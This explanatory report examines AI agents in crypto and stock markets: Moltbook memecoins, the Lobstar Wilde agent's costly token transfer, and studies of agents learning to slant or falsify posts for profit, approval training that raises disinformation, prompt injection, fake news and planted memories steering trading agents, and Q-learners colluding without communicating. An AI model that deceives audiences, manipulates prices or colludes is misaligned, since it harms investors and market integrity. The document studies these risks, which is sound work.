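Moltbook does not require human approval, at least in principle. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum where AI agents post and comment while people watch. Many of its agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people set up an agent on their own computer. The owner tells the agent to join and usually gives it a few personality traits.

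A memecoin called MOLT appeared at about the same time on Base, a blockchain network run by the crypto exchange Coinbase. Neither The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral* nor DL News' *What is Moltbook?* could establish whether Moltbook's team was involved. The publicity came mostly from X, where screenshots of the agents' conversations and arguments about them had gone viral. Base's account posted about the token's debut. The billionaire Justin Sun appeared to back it too, after a crypto exchange announced it would list the token.

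MOLT's trading volume exceeded $100 million in its first 24 hours, on January 30 and 31, and its market value reached $93 million. The price fell by as much as 75% on February 2, and the market value was $25.7 million the next day. Agents attracted the attention in this case, but DL News names a company and a billionaire as promoters, and neither outlet identifies any agents among the buyers.

Agents had a more direct part in the rush of new tokens on Base. Trading in tokens from Clanker, a service that creates them on request, reached a record $364 million on January 31, and the service recorded 21,870 launches on February 2. A related service, Clawnch, let agents launch a token from Moltbook and collect part of the trading fees. By February 3, it had launched more than 8,600 tokens and agents had earned over $1.3 million, an average of about $150 per token. An agent earns these fees whether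 the people who buy its token gain or lose money.

The most traded Clanker token that day was CLAWD, named after an agent built by the Ethereum developer Austin Griffith. A stranger, not Griffith or the agent, had created the token and arranged for all of the trading fees to go to the agent. Such a gift costs the stranger little and gives the agent and its owner a reason to talk about the token.

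In the largest study of Moltbook, *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, Ayan (2026) collected 2.19 million posts from the platform's first 61 days. Using a filter for token commands, Ayan found that 62.8% of the posts were token operations, nearly all of them minting. To mint, an agent posts a short line of code that names a token and an amount. A program outside Moltbook reads the post and credits the agent with the tokens. If the agent has linked a wallet, it can then move the tokens to Base and trade them. Outside developers introduced the system, and owners set up their agents to take part. On February 9, the busiest day, 96% of the 371,221 posts were token operations.

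Only 8% of these posts received a comment, compared with 61% of posts written in ordinary language. A trading agent that counted mentions of a token on Moltbook, like the one in the first section's example, would have wrongly treated these posts as a sign of growing interest.

Just 6,362 agents both minted and conversed. That is 3.6% of all the agents in the data, and 3.7% of those that wrote posts rather than only comments. The low figure counts against the idea that Moltbook was full of agents talking up tokens that they held. Several things could hide such agents, however:

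- Minting isn't trading. It creates tokens for the agent that posts the command, and no price moves until someone buys or sells.
- An agent can read a conversation and trade on it without posting anything.
- One person may own a minting agent and a talking agent, which the study would count as two separate agents.

Ayan's topic analysis classified 86,164 of the agents' posts, about a tenth of those in ordinary language, as crypto and finance. But the study didn't track prices, so it can't show whether any of those posts moved a market.

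Ayan found that, among agents that both minted and conversed and were active for at least a week, 59% moved towards conversation over time and 19% towards minting. Ayan suggests that owners may have started their agents on minting because it took little effort, and may have given them new instructions later, perhaps as minting paid less. If so, the apparent change in the agents' behavior was the result of their owners' decisions.

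It is also unclear how many of the posts came from agents. Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz found a flaw that let anyone pose as any agent on the site and edit existing posts (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*). Moltbook fixed the flaw with Wiz's help, but Nagli said there was still no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post. The site listed more than 1.6 million agents in early February, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in Moltbook's database. Nagli's agent had registered a million of the accounts. By late March, only 175,036 agents appeared in Ayan's data.

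Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, thought the posts were probably a mixture of writing by people, writing by AI, and writing by AI on topics that a person had chosen. Ayan couldn't separate these either. This doubt matters less for the minting posts, because a person who sets up a program to post the same line of code thousands of times has automated the activity, with or without a language model.

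### Lobstar Wilde

The agent with the most freedom over its own money, Lobstar Wilde, also made the most expensive mistake. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built it on OpenClaw and gave it an X account, access to trading software and a wallet holding $50,000 worth of SOL, Solana's currency. On February 20, 2026, he wrote on X that he had told it to make no mistakes. The goal was to turn the money into $1 million, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. Pash later gave a looser version of the instructions in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash, where he recalled telling the agent to be itself and have fun.

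Within hours the agent had thousands of followers. Strangers created a token called LOBSTAR, gave the agent 5% of the supply and directed the trading fees to its wallet. The agent read philosophy and posted about it. It also made a routine of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sending the tokens to someone who had asked it for money, and mocking the recipient in a post. The posts drew attention to the token, trading in it produced fees, and the fees paid for more gifts, without anyone approving each step. Pash called this "a self-sustaining machine powered by charity and humiliation".

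Then the agent's session crashed because one of its commands to a software tool had a name longer than the model provider's 200-character limit, and the provider rejected every request that contained it. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts before it condenses a long conversation, but a crash skips that step. Pash had to start a new session. The agent still had its personality files and notes, and at Pash's suggestion it read through its old conversations. It picked up the habit of giving tokens away, but didn't learn that it already owned 5% of the supply, because it had never written that down.

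The next request came from a user called treasure David, who claimed that an uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, about $320, for treatment. The agent bought around $300 worth of LOBSTAR. It checked its balance only after the purchase, saw about 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought them all, and sent them. At the price implied by SolanaFloor's figures, $300 would have bought about 36,000 tokens.

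Pash at first suspected a prompt injection (text written to make a model follow an outsider's instructions) but concluded that nobody had attacked the agent. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* attributes the transfer to a misreading of the request. Pash's explanation is more specific and fits the events better, since the agent had bought roughly the right amount before it sent the wrong one. The agent's own post about the accident wrongly put the intended gift at $4, which would have misled anyone investigating from its public statements.

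Estimates of what the agent gave away range from about $250,000 (ForkLog) to $450,000 (Pash). The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes and reportedly got around $40,000. That is about 9% of SolanaFloor's $441,000 valuation, probably because such a large sale drove down the price. Blockchain transfers are irreversible, so the agent couldn't take the tokens back.

The agent then posted about the mistake, and the post went viral. People called the agent an idiot, and many of them traded the token. According to Pash, LOBSTAR's market value passed its earlier level within an hour. SolanaFloor put it at about $13 million within 24 hours, on $42 million of trading. If 5% of the tokens had been worth $441,000, the whole supply was worth roughly $9 million before the accident, so its value rose by nearly half afterward. By the end of the weekend the wallet held more than $300,000, well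 on the way to $1 million, but the money came largely from fees on other people's trades rather than from skill at trading.

Some traders wondered whether the accident was a publicity stunt. The public blockchain records the transfer and the sale, but the explanation comes only from Pash, and the attention benefited the agent's wallet. Either way, traders responded to an embarrassing loss much as they might have responded to good news. As in the run on Silicon Valley Bank, the amount of attention was a better guide to how people acted than the mood of the posts.

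### Who bought, and how far the losses spread

In all three cases people created the main tokens, and the agents mostly publicized them. Lobstar Wilde bought tokens, but only a few hundred dollars' worth at a time. In terms of the feedback gain, the AI systems raised the number of posts and perhaps the buying that each post attracted, while human crowds seem to have supplied much of the money. The evidence for this is indirect, because a wallet address doesn't show whether its owner is a person or a program, and some buyers were probably automated. But the holders who coaxed Truth Terminal, the billionaire who appeared to back MOLT and the crowd that mocked Lobstar Wilde all acted in public.

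Nobody has published a total for what buyers lost. GOAT's market value fell by about $1.3 billion from its peak, but most holders hadn't paid the peak price, and few could have sold at it. A sale of 5% of LOBSTAR tokens, for example, raised less than a tenth of their quoted value. Part of the money buyers lost went to platforms and agents as trading fees.

These markets were also small. At its peak, GOAT was worth less than a tenth of the $19 billion of positions that crypto exchanges closed on October 10, 2025, and MOLT and LOBSTAR were far smaller. None of the coverage of the three tokens describes a lender, exchange or bank getting into difficulty because of them.

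Borrowing is the most likely route to wider damage, and it reached GOAT early. Two weeks after the token's launch, the exchange Binance began offering futures on it with leverage of up to 75 to 1, according to The Block. At that ratio, a price move of about 1.3% against a trader wipes out their stake. Most of the trading eventually moved to futures. When CoinGecko listed GOAT's market value at $14 million in 2026, daily trading in its futures was 28 times the trading in the token itself, and open futures positions were worth more than half the token's market value. With that much leverage and so little trading in the token, a modest sale of it could force liquidations in the futures. Because the market was so small, though, the losses would fall mainly on the futures traders.

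## How agents learn to sway an audience, and how audiences sway agents

The memecoin cases don't show whether an agent would learn to sway an audience if nobody suggested it, because people gave those agents their goals and made the main tokens. Experiments can test this better, since the experimenter chooses the agent's reward and who reads its posts.

### Influence as a means to a reward

An agent rewarded only for profit may end up posting false stories even if its owner never told it to deceive anyone, because training makes it more likely to repeat whatever kinds of posts tend to come before profits.

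Suppose an agent holds x shares, with x negative if it has bet on a fall. It publishes a post with mood m, where −1 is very gloomy and 1 is very enthusiastic. Readers' trades move the price by k dollars per unit of mood, and everything else moves it by e dollars. The agent's profit is

x(e + km)

This profit changes at the rate kx as m increases. Training therefore pushes the mood up when the agent owns shares and down when it has bet against them, more strongly if the position is larger or the readers respond more. If nobody trades on the posts, k is zero and training doesn't push the mood either way.

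If an agent's posts depend on the audience's response in this way, the agent has learned to influence its audience as a means to a reward. One could test for this by cutting the agent off from its audience and letting it continue to learn. The slant in its posts should fade, whereas an agent instructed to deceive would keep deceiving readers who ignored it.

The formula has no term for truth, so a true post earns as much as a false one that moves the price by the same amount. Training therefore favors falsehood only where it influences readers more or is easier to produce.

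However, agents that deceive without instruction haven't always learned to do so from feedback. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), LLM agents competing in simulated bidding had deception rates above 84% by default, before they could learn from results. Explicit permission to deceive raised the paper's measure of falsehood density in GPT-5's bids from 0.64 to 0.78, but didn't raise the agents' win rates. The agents had no information about which falsehoods worked, and audience feedback can provide it.

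### A trader that learned to post

Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a reinforcement learner both a trading account and a social media account in a simulated market. The learner sees its own holdings, its open orders and recent snapshots of the order book. About every 30 seconds it chooses two numbers:

- The number of shares to buy or sell. It may hold up to 1,000 shares or bet against up to 1,000.
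- A mood between −1 and 1. The program turns this into a phrase such as "extremely negative" and asks a small language model, Meta's Llama 3.2, to write a stock analyst's post in that mood about the latest orders.

The learner's reward is the percentage change in the value of its portfolio. The learner receives no reward for the posts themselves and isn't told what either number does.

About once a minute, a second trader samples recent posts from the feed, uses another language model to label each as positive, neutral or negative, and trades on the assumption that the price will move with the prevailing mood. Most of these posts are background chatter, drawn from more than 500,000 that Llama wrote about real orders.

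Byrd simulated the market by replaying all the historical Nasdaq orders for nine symbols on five days. Eight were companies, such as Apple and NVIDIA, and one was a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The two traders' orders entered the same order book and could move the simulated price, but the historical orders stayed the same whatever the traders did.

There were 180 trials in which the learner could only trade and another 180 in which it could also post. The averages across the nine symbols were as follows:

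| Condition | Learner's profit per day | Follower's profit per day |
|---|---|---|
| Learner trades only | $533 | −$17.30 |
| Learner trades and posts | $803 | −$19.75 |

Posting raised the learner's average profit by about 50% and increased the follower's losses by 14%. The learner's profit rose for seven of the nine symbols and fell for Alphabet and Palantir. Byrd concludes that the learner had learned to use its posts to influence prices in its favor.

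The numbers are weaker evidence for this than they look. Results varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of more than $2,000 for several symbols, and Byrd reports no significance test. If the trials were independent, the published averages and spreads imply a standard error of about $200 for the $270 gain, so chance could plausibly explain it. A fair coin would also come up heads at least seven times out of nine about 9% of the time. Comparing the conditions stock by stock and day by day might give a firmer answer.

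The source of the extra money is also unclear. Posting earned the learner another $270 a day but cost the follower only $2.45. The rest may have come from the replayed orders. If cheerful posts led the follower to buy and the price rose slightly, the learner could sell at that better price to historical buyers, who couldn't react. But the paper doesn't report how closely the mood of the posts matched the learner's position, as the formula above predicts it should. It also doesn't include trials with a random mood, which would show whether the choice of mood mattered. The learner's trading cost the follower much more than its posts did. The follower made about $11 a day when it had the market to itself.

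In both conditions, Byrd tested the learner on the data it had trained on. When Byrd tested it by itself on a later half hour, its average profit was about $20, compared with more than $500 on the training hour. Most of what it had learned about trading applied only to that hour, and the same may be true of what it learned about posting.

The follower could not learn, whereas a person who kept losing money on a feed would probably stop trusting it, which would lower k. Byrd proposes replacing the follower with a second learner to find out how much manipulation it takes before the feed loses its audience.

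The experiment separates the slant of a post from its falsehoods. The learner controlled only the mood, and Llama wrote the text, including facts it had made up. One post complained that someone was unloading 10,000 shares, though no such sale had taken place around that time, and accused other traders of a pump and dump. A developer who connected a well-behaved trading program to a language model that makes up facts could get false market claims even if neither had learned to deceive.

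### Training models to win approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win an audience's approval. Two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of every item. GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated readers with different life stories, who commented on each version and picked the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the version that most readers picked. A variant called text feedback also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

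After training with text feedback, Qwen's social media posts beat the untrained model's posts in 57.5% of contests, where 50% would mean no improvement. Llama's won 52.4%. The gains in the other tasks ranged from about half a percentage point for Qwen's sales pitches to almost six points for Llama's.

El and Zou then used GPT-4o to look for harmful content in messages about 1,024 new items per task. Their prompts had told the models to stay truthful. With text feedback, the share of messages with harmful content changed as follows:

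| Harmful content | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior in social media posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

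Nine of the ten rates rose. The best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is for Qwen, whose false posts rose from about 17 in 1,024 to 49. That is a large increase from a low base, and some of the errors were small. In one example, the trained model gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article's figure was at least 78.

The link between winning and lying is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, while Qwen's sales pitches contained more misrepresentation but hardly won more often. The abstract also pairs some gains with harms from a different model or training method. Its 6.3% increase in sales comes from one training method and its 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from the other, while its election figures combine one model's gain in votes with the other model's harms. The social media figures do match.

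People also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the result with simulated readers. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but it does not show that false claims were the reason.

The results on harm depend on the audience. When El and Zou described their simulated readers by age, income and other demographic facts instead of life stories, the models again learned to win. Misrepresentation and populism again rose, by 18% and 19% on average. But disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell by about 6%. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts still rose by 77% with text feedback but fell by 12% with the simpler method. El and Zou acknowledge that simulated readers have little chance to check a claim, while real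 readers can look it up and punish the author.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The nearest later evidence is *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), in which LLM agents ran competing businesses and emailed one another. An automated classifier judged 12.6% of their 2,583 emails to be misaligned, including some in each of the 20 runs, although nothing in the setup was designed to elicit deception. The study supports the idea that competing agents mislead one another without being instructed to. It doesn't support the claim that an audience's rewards make this worse, because the models weren't trained on approval during the study.

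### Feedback without retraining

An audience can also change how a language model behaves without retraining, as the mentions of GOAT did with Truth Terminal. Alexander Pan and colleagues described this in 2024, in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In one of their examples, an agent posts on Twitter to gain engagement. As it retrieves and revises its earlier tweets, they become more engaging but also more toxic.

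*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such effects among 148,000 agents on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents. It compared what each agent wrote before and after its most upvoted post with the personality description in its profile. Of the 9,214 agents with enough data, 71% wrote posts less like their description afterward. The average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Agents whose top post had scored higher seemed to drift more.

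This fits the idea that agents chase approval, but the study only observed them, and other explanations are at least as good. Agents' writing drifted away from their descriptions over their first week anyway. Token-minting commands made up 57% of all posts in the data and have little to do with an agent's personality, so an agent that began minting after its most popular post would show the same drift. Owners could also have changed their agents' instructions. Feng and colleagues report that popular agents posted more after their best-received post, but an agent whose best-received post came early would have most of its posts still to come whether or not the votes affected it. An experiment that gave votes to randomly chosen posts would be more convincing.

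### False news, hidden instructions and planted memories

Truth Terminal's followers coaxed it into promoting GOAT without hacking any system. People who want to influence how an agent trades can put similar pressure on it, and lying to the agent is often easier than getting it to follow orders.

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested the effects of injected instructions (prompt injection) and fabricated news on about 10,000 trading decisions involving 15 American stocks, mostly made by a simple agent built on GPT-4o-mini. Injected instructions changed the agent's trade in 14% of cases, compared with 62% for fabricated news, counting any change in the action or the number of shares, even one useless to an attacker. Because the agent's job is to act on news, a false report can change its trade without making it break any rule, and a filter that searches for suspicious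 commands will find none. The agent responded more to surface signs of credibility than to evidence.

Larger models resisted some kinds of false information, but false factual reports still succeeded against GPT-4o 93% of the time, and GPT-5 did no better. When several agents debated the trade, the success rate was still 74%. Arranging the agents in a hierarchy cut it to 9%, although the false story still appeared in their intermediate reports.

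Other tests have produced lower rates. In one that Ren and colleagues describe, 69% of fake news items reached the agent's decision but only 26.7% changed the trade. Their survey also covers a study in which models largely copied the analyst rating in a report, even if it was fake.

The low rate for prompt injection may not hold against a determined attacker. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites tests on general-purpose agents in which hidden instructions succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 27% against GPT-5.3-Codex and 30% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks first adapted to other models succeeded 63% of the time when reused against GPT-5.4 and 93% against Gemini 3 Pro.

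*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* mainly reviews 15 academic designs for LLM trading systems. None of the papers describes a system that both records where a news item came from and confirms it with a second source before trading. None of the seven designs with released code enforces a position or loss limit outside the language model. These are research prototypes, and none of the released code can send an order to a broker. A firm that used one would have to add that connection and could add controls at the same time, but a hobbyist might add only the connection.

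Three newer models also did poorly. Wang and Saxena gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash a position of 300 shares and an unsourced headline about a regulatory investigation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, usually the whole position. All three also sold everything in response to a fake press release that had briefly cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 2000.

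Luna was more careful with two other real hoaxes, a 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account and a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. It held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions and nearly always explained that the news needed confirmation. Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions when it saw the original 2013 tweet, but in 96% when the researchers changed one name. It had probably recognized the hoax from its training data, which would not help with a new hoax.

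Wang and Saxena simulated the market for a thinly traded share with up to 800 agents that decided as these models had. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. The fake headline on its own lowered the price by 0.1%. The price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, in 92% with 200, and in every run with 300 or more. It usually recovered within minutes as other traders bought, but the agents had already sold their owners' shares near the bottom. When all the agents used Luna, they ignored the 2013 tweet. The simulation describes a bad case because it assumes that all the agents use one model and almost all of them see the headline.

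False information does more lasting damage if it gets into an agent's memory. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) studied ElizaOS, a software framework for agents that handle crypto. An attacker could plant a false memory through the chat service Discord and affect what the agent did on X, because the agent used one memory for both services. Warnings in the agent's prompt did not reliably prevent an unauthorized transfer. This differs from ordinary persuasion because the agent treats the planted text as a record of its own past, so skepticism toward strangers' posts offers little protection.

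An agent's design can limit the harm from fake news even when the news sways its decisions. In *TradeTrap* (2025), coordinated fake news pulled the returns of a flexible, adaptive agent back toward the market benchmark. The false stories also drove the decisions of an agent that followed a more fixed procedure, but its returns stayed stable because the procedure left it less room to act on them.

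### When the agent means what it posts

An agent can profit from its audience without misleading anyone. Suppose an agent estimates that a share trading at $10 is worth $12. It buys 1,000 shares, posts its estimate and reasoning, and discloses that it owns the shares. Followers find the argument convincing and buy until the price reaches $12, and the agent sells for a profit of about $2,000. Investors who publish research on shares they own do much the same.

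The agent may well have learned to post because its followers respond, so it may be influencing them as a means to a reward. That alone would not be market manipulation, which means trading or publishing to create a false price and profit from it. If the estimate was sound, the posts moved the price closer to the share's value. Byrd's definition of a pump and dump, taken from the American market regulator, also requires false or exaggerated claims and an intent to raise the price before selling.

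Small changes make the case harder. Followers might get carried away and push the price to $15. If the agent sells to them at $15 and leaves up the post calling the share cheap, it profits from a price that it estimates is too high and that its own post helps to sustain. The post was sincere when written, but the agent's trades now contradict it. Or the agent might form honest opinions about 50 companies' shares but publish only the favorable ones about shares it owns. Each post would be sincere, but the feed as a whole would mislead readers.

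Training can also affect an agent's opinion. If an LLM agent's estimates feed into its posts and developers reward it for the resulting profits, training will favor estimates that make persuasive posts. The agent might then overvalue whatever it owns and report that estimate faithfully. Its posts would be sincere only in the sense that they match the estimates that guide its trades, and both could be wrong in the same profitable direction. Byrd's learner can't be sincere or insincere in this sense, because it has no estimate of value to report and just picks the mood.

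A good forecasting record doesn't prove that posts contain real information, because followers who buy on a forecast help make it come true. The price after followers stop buying is better evidence. If it stays up, the post probably contained real information, and if it falls back, the post probably just created temporary demand, although later news can make the two hard to tell apart.

A developer can run a more direct test that avoids the usual legal question of intent. The developer gives copies of the agent the same information about a share, but has one own it, one bet against it and one hold no position, then compares their posts and private estimates. If the posts change with the position while the estimates stay the same, the agent is slanting what it publishes. If the estimates change too, the reward has probably distorted the agent's judgment, and asking whether it believes its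 posts would not reveal the problem.

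## Collusion and price manipulation without an agreement

Traders can also raise their profits without influencing an audience, by competing less with one another. This is collusion if they jointly profit from holding back, whether or not they agreed to do so. People usually have to talk to arrange it, which leaves evidence for investigators, but programs that learn by trial and error may be able to collude without communicating.

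### What traders gain by holding back

Suppose two traders, A and B, both know that a share trading at $10 is worth $11.20. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $0.10, and both pay the price that results from their combined orders.

| Situation | A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 4,000 | 4,000 | $10.80 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Cartel | 3,000 | 3,000 | $10.60 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
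| A cheats on the cartel | 4,500 | 3,000 | $10.75 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

Under competition, neither trader can earn more by changing only their own order. If both buy less, they pay a lower price and each earns 12.5% more. The price then moves only halfway to the share's value, instead of two thirds of the way, so other people learn less from it.

But A can earn another $225 by cheating with a larger order. So both traders will keep holding back only if cheating would cost them more later than it earns now, or if they haven't worked out that a larger order would earn more.

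### One update of a Q-table

Q-learning is a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each state, meaning a situation it can distinguish, and a column for each action. Each entry estimates the total profit from taking that action now and the best-rated actions afterward, with later profits counting for less. Here is an invented table for a trader that sees only whether the last price was moderate or extreme, in thousands of dollars:

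| Last price | Small order | Large order |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 34.0 | 34.1 |
| Extreme | 31.0 | 32.0 |

After each trade, the program updates the entry for the action it took:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + ρ × best entry in the next state)

The learning rate, α, is the weight on the latest experience, and ρ discounts the future. Let α be 0.1 and ρ be 0.95. After a moderate price, the program sends a large order, earns $2,000 and pushes the price to an extreme level, where the best entry is 32.0. The entry for a large order after a moderate price becomes

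0.9 × 34.1 + 0.1 × (2.0 + 0.95 × 32.0) = 33.93

This is below 34.0, so the program will now prefer a small order after a moderate price. The large order was profitable, but it led to a state with lower expected future profits. The program uses only these numbers and has no representation of a rival or a punishment.

A program that always took the best-rated action would never test whether its low ratings were wrong. Q-learners therefore explore, meaning they sometimes choose an action at random. Designers usually make exploration rarer as training goes on.

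### A market with two Q-learners

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market with two Q-learners. Each period brings a new asset, comparable to an option about to expire, and the Q-learners know exactly what it will pay. Noise traders buy or sell at random. Another group of investors ignores news about the asset, buying when the price is below its usual level and selling when it is above. The market maker can't tell the Q-learners' orders from the noise traders'. It uses past data to estimate a price that limits both its pricing errors and the amount of the asset it has to hold.

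Each learner sees the asset's current value, the previous asset's value and the previous price, and chooses among 15 order sizes. Its table has 46,500 entries. The learning rate is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.95. The learners can't communicate or see each other's orders. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, continuing each one until no learner's preferred actions had changed for a million periods.

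The researchers measured profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the level of a perfect cartel. With little noise trading, the learners averaged about 0.75, which corresponds to profits about 10% above the competitive level. This gain is modest because even a perfect cartel of two would earn only about an eighth more than competitors. As noise trading increased, the score fell and then rose again. The learners restrained their trading at both low and high noise levels, but for different reasons.

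### Little noise: punishment through the price

When noise trading is light, the last price is a fairly good indicator of whether someone traded aggressively. Dou and colleagues tested whether the learners used this information by forcing one of them to send a larger order for one period. That learner gained and the other lost. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. They responded the same way, but more weakly, in the period after that.

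When the researchers disturbed the price with an extra noise order equal to 0.25% of a learner's usual order, the learners didn't react, but disturbances of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off similarly aggressive trading. Economists call reacting this way to price moves above a threshold a price-trigger strategy. A learner can't tell whether a rival or a noise trader moved the price, so it also punishes rivals that didn't cause the move.

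The most convincing test removed the previous price from what the learners could see. The score fell from 0.75 to zero.

The learners arrive at this strategy in stages. While both act mostly at random, large orders do better on average, so each learner rates them highly in every state. As exploration fades, both send large orders, prices become extreme, and the entries for extreme prices settle at low values because profits there are low. Large orders after a moderate price then lose value because they lead to extreme prices, and eventually they are rated below small orders, as in the example above. Both learners switch to small orders after moderate prices and earn more, which raises the rating of small orders further. The punishment, a large order, remains the best-rated response to an extreme price.

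This route also needs many investors who ignore news. If there are few, the market maker focuses on working out the asset's value from the orders it receives. Informed traders must then trade cautiously to hide what they know, so their orders no longer stand out from the noise.

### Much noise: bad luck that nobody corrects

If a learner tries a large buy order just as noise traders happen to buy heavily, the price can overshoot the asset's value and the learner can take a big loss. It then gives the large order a low rating and stops using it, so it gets no further results to correct for the bad luck. If the noise traders had sold instead, the learner would have made a big profit and overrated the large order, but it would have kept sending large orders, and their average results would have corrected the rating.

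Only the pessimistic mistakes last, and large orders produce most of them because their results vary most. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, or "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the price-trigger strategy. When they forced one learner to trade more aggressively in a noisy market, it profited at the other's expense, and the other didn't react. Changing how much weight the learners gave to future profits had little effect, as expected if no threat of later punishment was restraining them. When the learning rate was close enough to zero, the learners averaged over much more experience and did find the larger orders.

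Whether this is collusion depends on the definition. Dou and colleagues require that traders earn profits above the competitive level and that a trader could gain by deviating at the others' expense. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, also require enforcement, meaning that rivals respond to cheating in a way that makes it unprofitable. To test for it, they copy a running market, force one trader in the copy to cheat, and compare how its rival behaves in the two versions.

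Tran and Yu's Q-learners cut their orders 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. Yet the rival never reacted to cheating, and cheating was profitable. Learners that counted only current-period profit, which later punishment couldn't affect, cut their orders even more. These results agree with Dou and colleagues' theory, which predicts over-pruning in markets like this one, where no investors ignore news. The two papers disagree about what happens when noise is low. Tran and Yu found that the rival did respond to cheating then, but too weakly to make it unprofitable, while Dou and colleagues' tests suggested that small deviations were unprofitable.

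Outside the simulation, a firm that noticed an unenforced cartel could break it by trading more aggressively, and would earn more from the first day. Dou and colleagues found a similar incentive in noisy markets, where a learner with a low learning rate did well against one with a high rate. They argue that firms might still settle on crude algorithms because all of them earn less once everyone improves. In their simulations, learners that could choose their own rate did settle on crude algorithms. But a trading firm that found a better algorithm would have to give up an immediate profit to keep the arrangement going.

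### Who pays, and what prices stop showing

With little noise, each of the two learners earned about 54 units per period, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108 in total. With a lot of noise, the learners' profits were about the same, but those investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. Most of these losses come from trading against a trader who knows the asset's value, and would occur even if the learners competed. If collusion raised profits by about 10%, it accounted for roughly 10 of the 108 units.

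Collusion also made prices less accurate and the market less liquid. Dou and colleagues measure how informative prices are by comparing the variance of informed orders with the variance of noise orders. A cartel of two sends orders three quarters the size of those sent by two traders who compete, which lowers this measure by 44%. The researchers measure liquidity by how little of the asset the market maker must take on when noise traders place an order.

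Adding traders, up to nine, made prices more informative relative to those under a cartel of the same size. The collusion score also fell once there were four or more traders when noise was low, but it rose when noise was high, although the paper's theory predicts a fall. Adding competitors may therefore not correct over-pruning.

### Learners that plan ahead

The same three economists then studied Q-learners with a planning module, which estimates how an order will affect the prices the learner faces later. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market in which a few informed speculators trade alongside investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Other traders push mispriced assets back towards their value, but have limited means to do so.

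Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank, shows the path on which the learners settled:

1. The asset's fundamental value rises.
2. The learners buy together, and the price rises by more than the value did.
3. Investors who follow prices see the rise and buy as well.
4. The learners sell to them together, and the price falls back to the new value.

The same scheme can push prices down, with the learners selling first and buying back later. The learners reached it without communicating. It has the effects of market manipulation, although it starts from real news and nobody publishes a false claim.

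Such a plan is harder to sustain than holding back. Once the price is far above value, each learner would do best by selling before the others, so the plan is hardest to maintain when the most money is at stake. And if no bubble forms, the learners have little way to punish one that didn't do its part. Dou reports that the learners overcame both problems with layered price-trigger rules. They converged on the scheme when many investors followed prices strongly. Q-learners without the planning module behaved differently.

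### Why followers make it pay

A trader who buys shares and then sells them doesn't profit from their own price impact. Suppose the price rises by $0.10 for every 1,000 shares bought and falls by $0.10 for every 1,000 sold. A trader who gradually buys 10,000 shares raises the price by $1 and pays an average of $0.50 above the starting price. Selling them gradually brings the price back down, and the trader receives the same average price, so they make no profit even before trading costs.

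Now suppose some traders buy whenever the price rises, with a feedback gain, g, of 0.3. They respond to the $1 rise by adding another $0.30. The manipulator sells at prices that are $0.30 higher throughout and makes $3,000. In general, if Q is the number of shares and λ is the price impact in dollars per share,

profit = gλQ²

The profit is zero if g is zero, and it shrinks if other traders correct the price by selling before the manipulator sells. The formula also shows why manipulators gain by buying at the same time. If two manipulators each buy 10,000 shares, they lift the price by $2, the followers add $0.60, and each manipulator earns $6,000.

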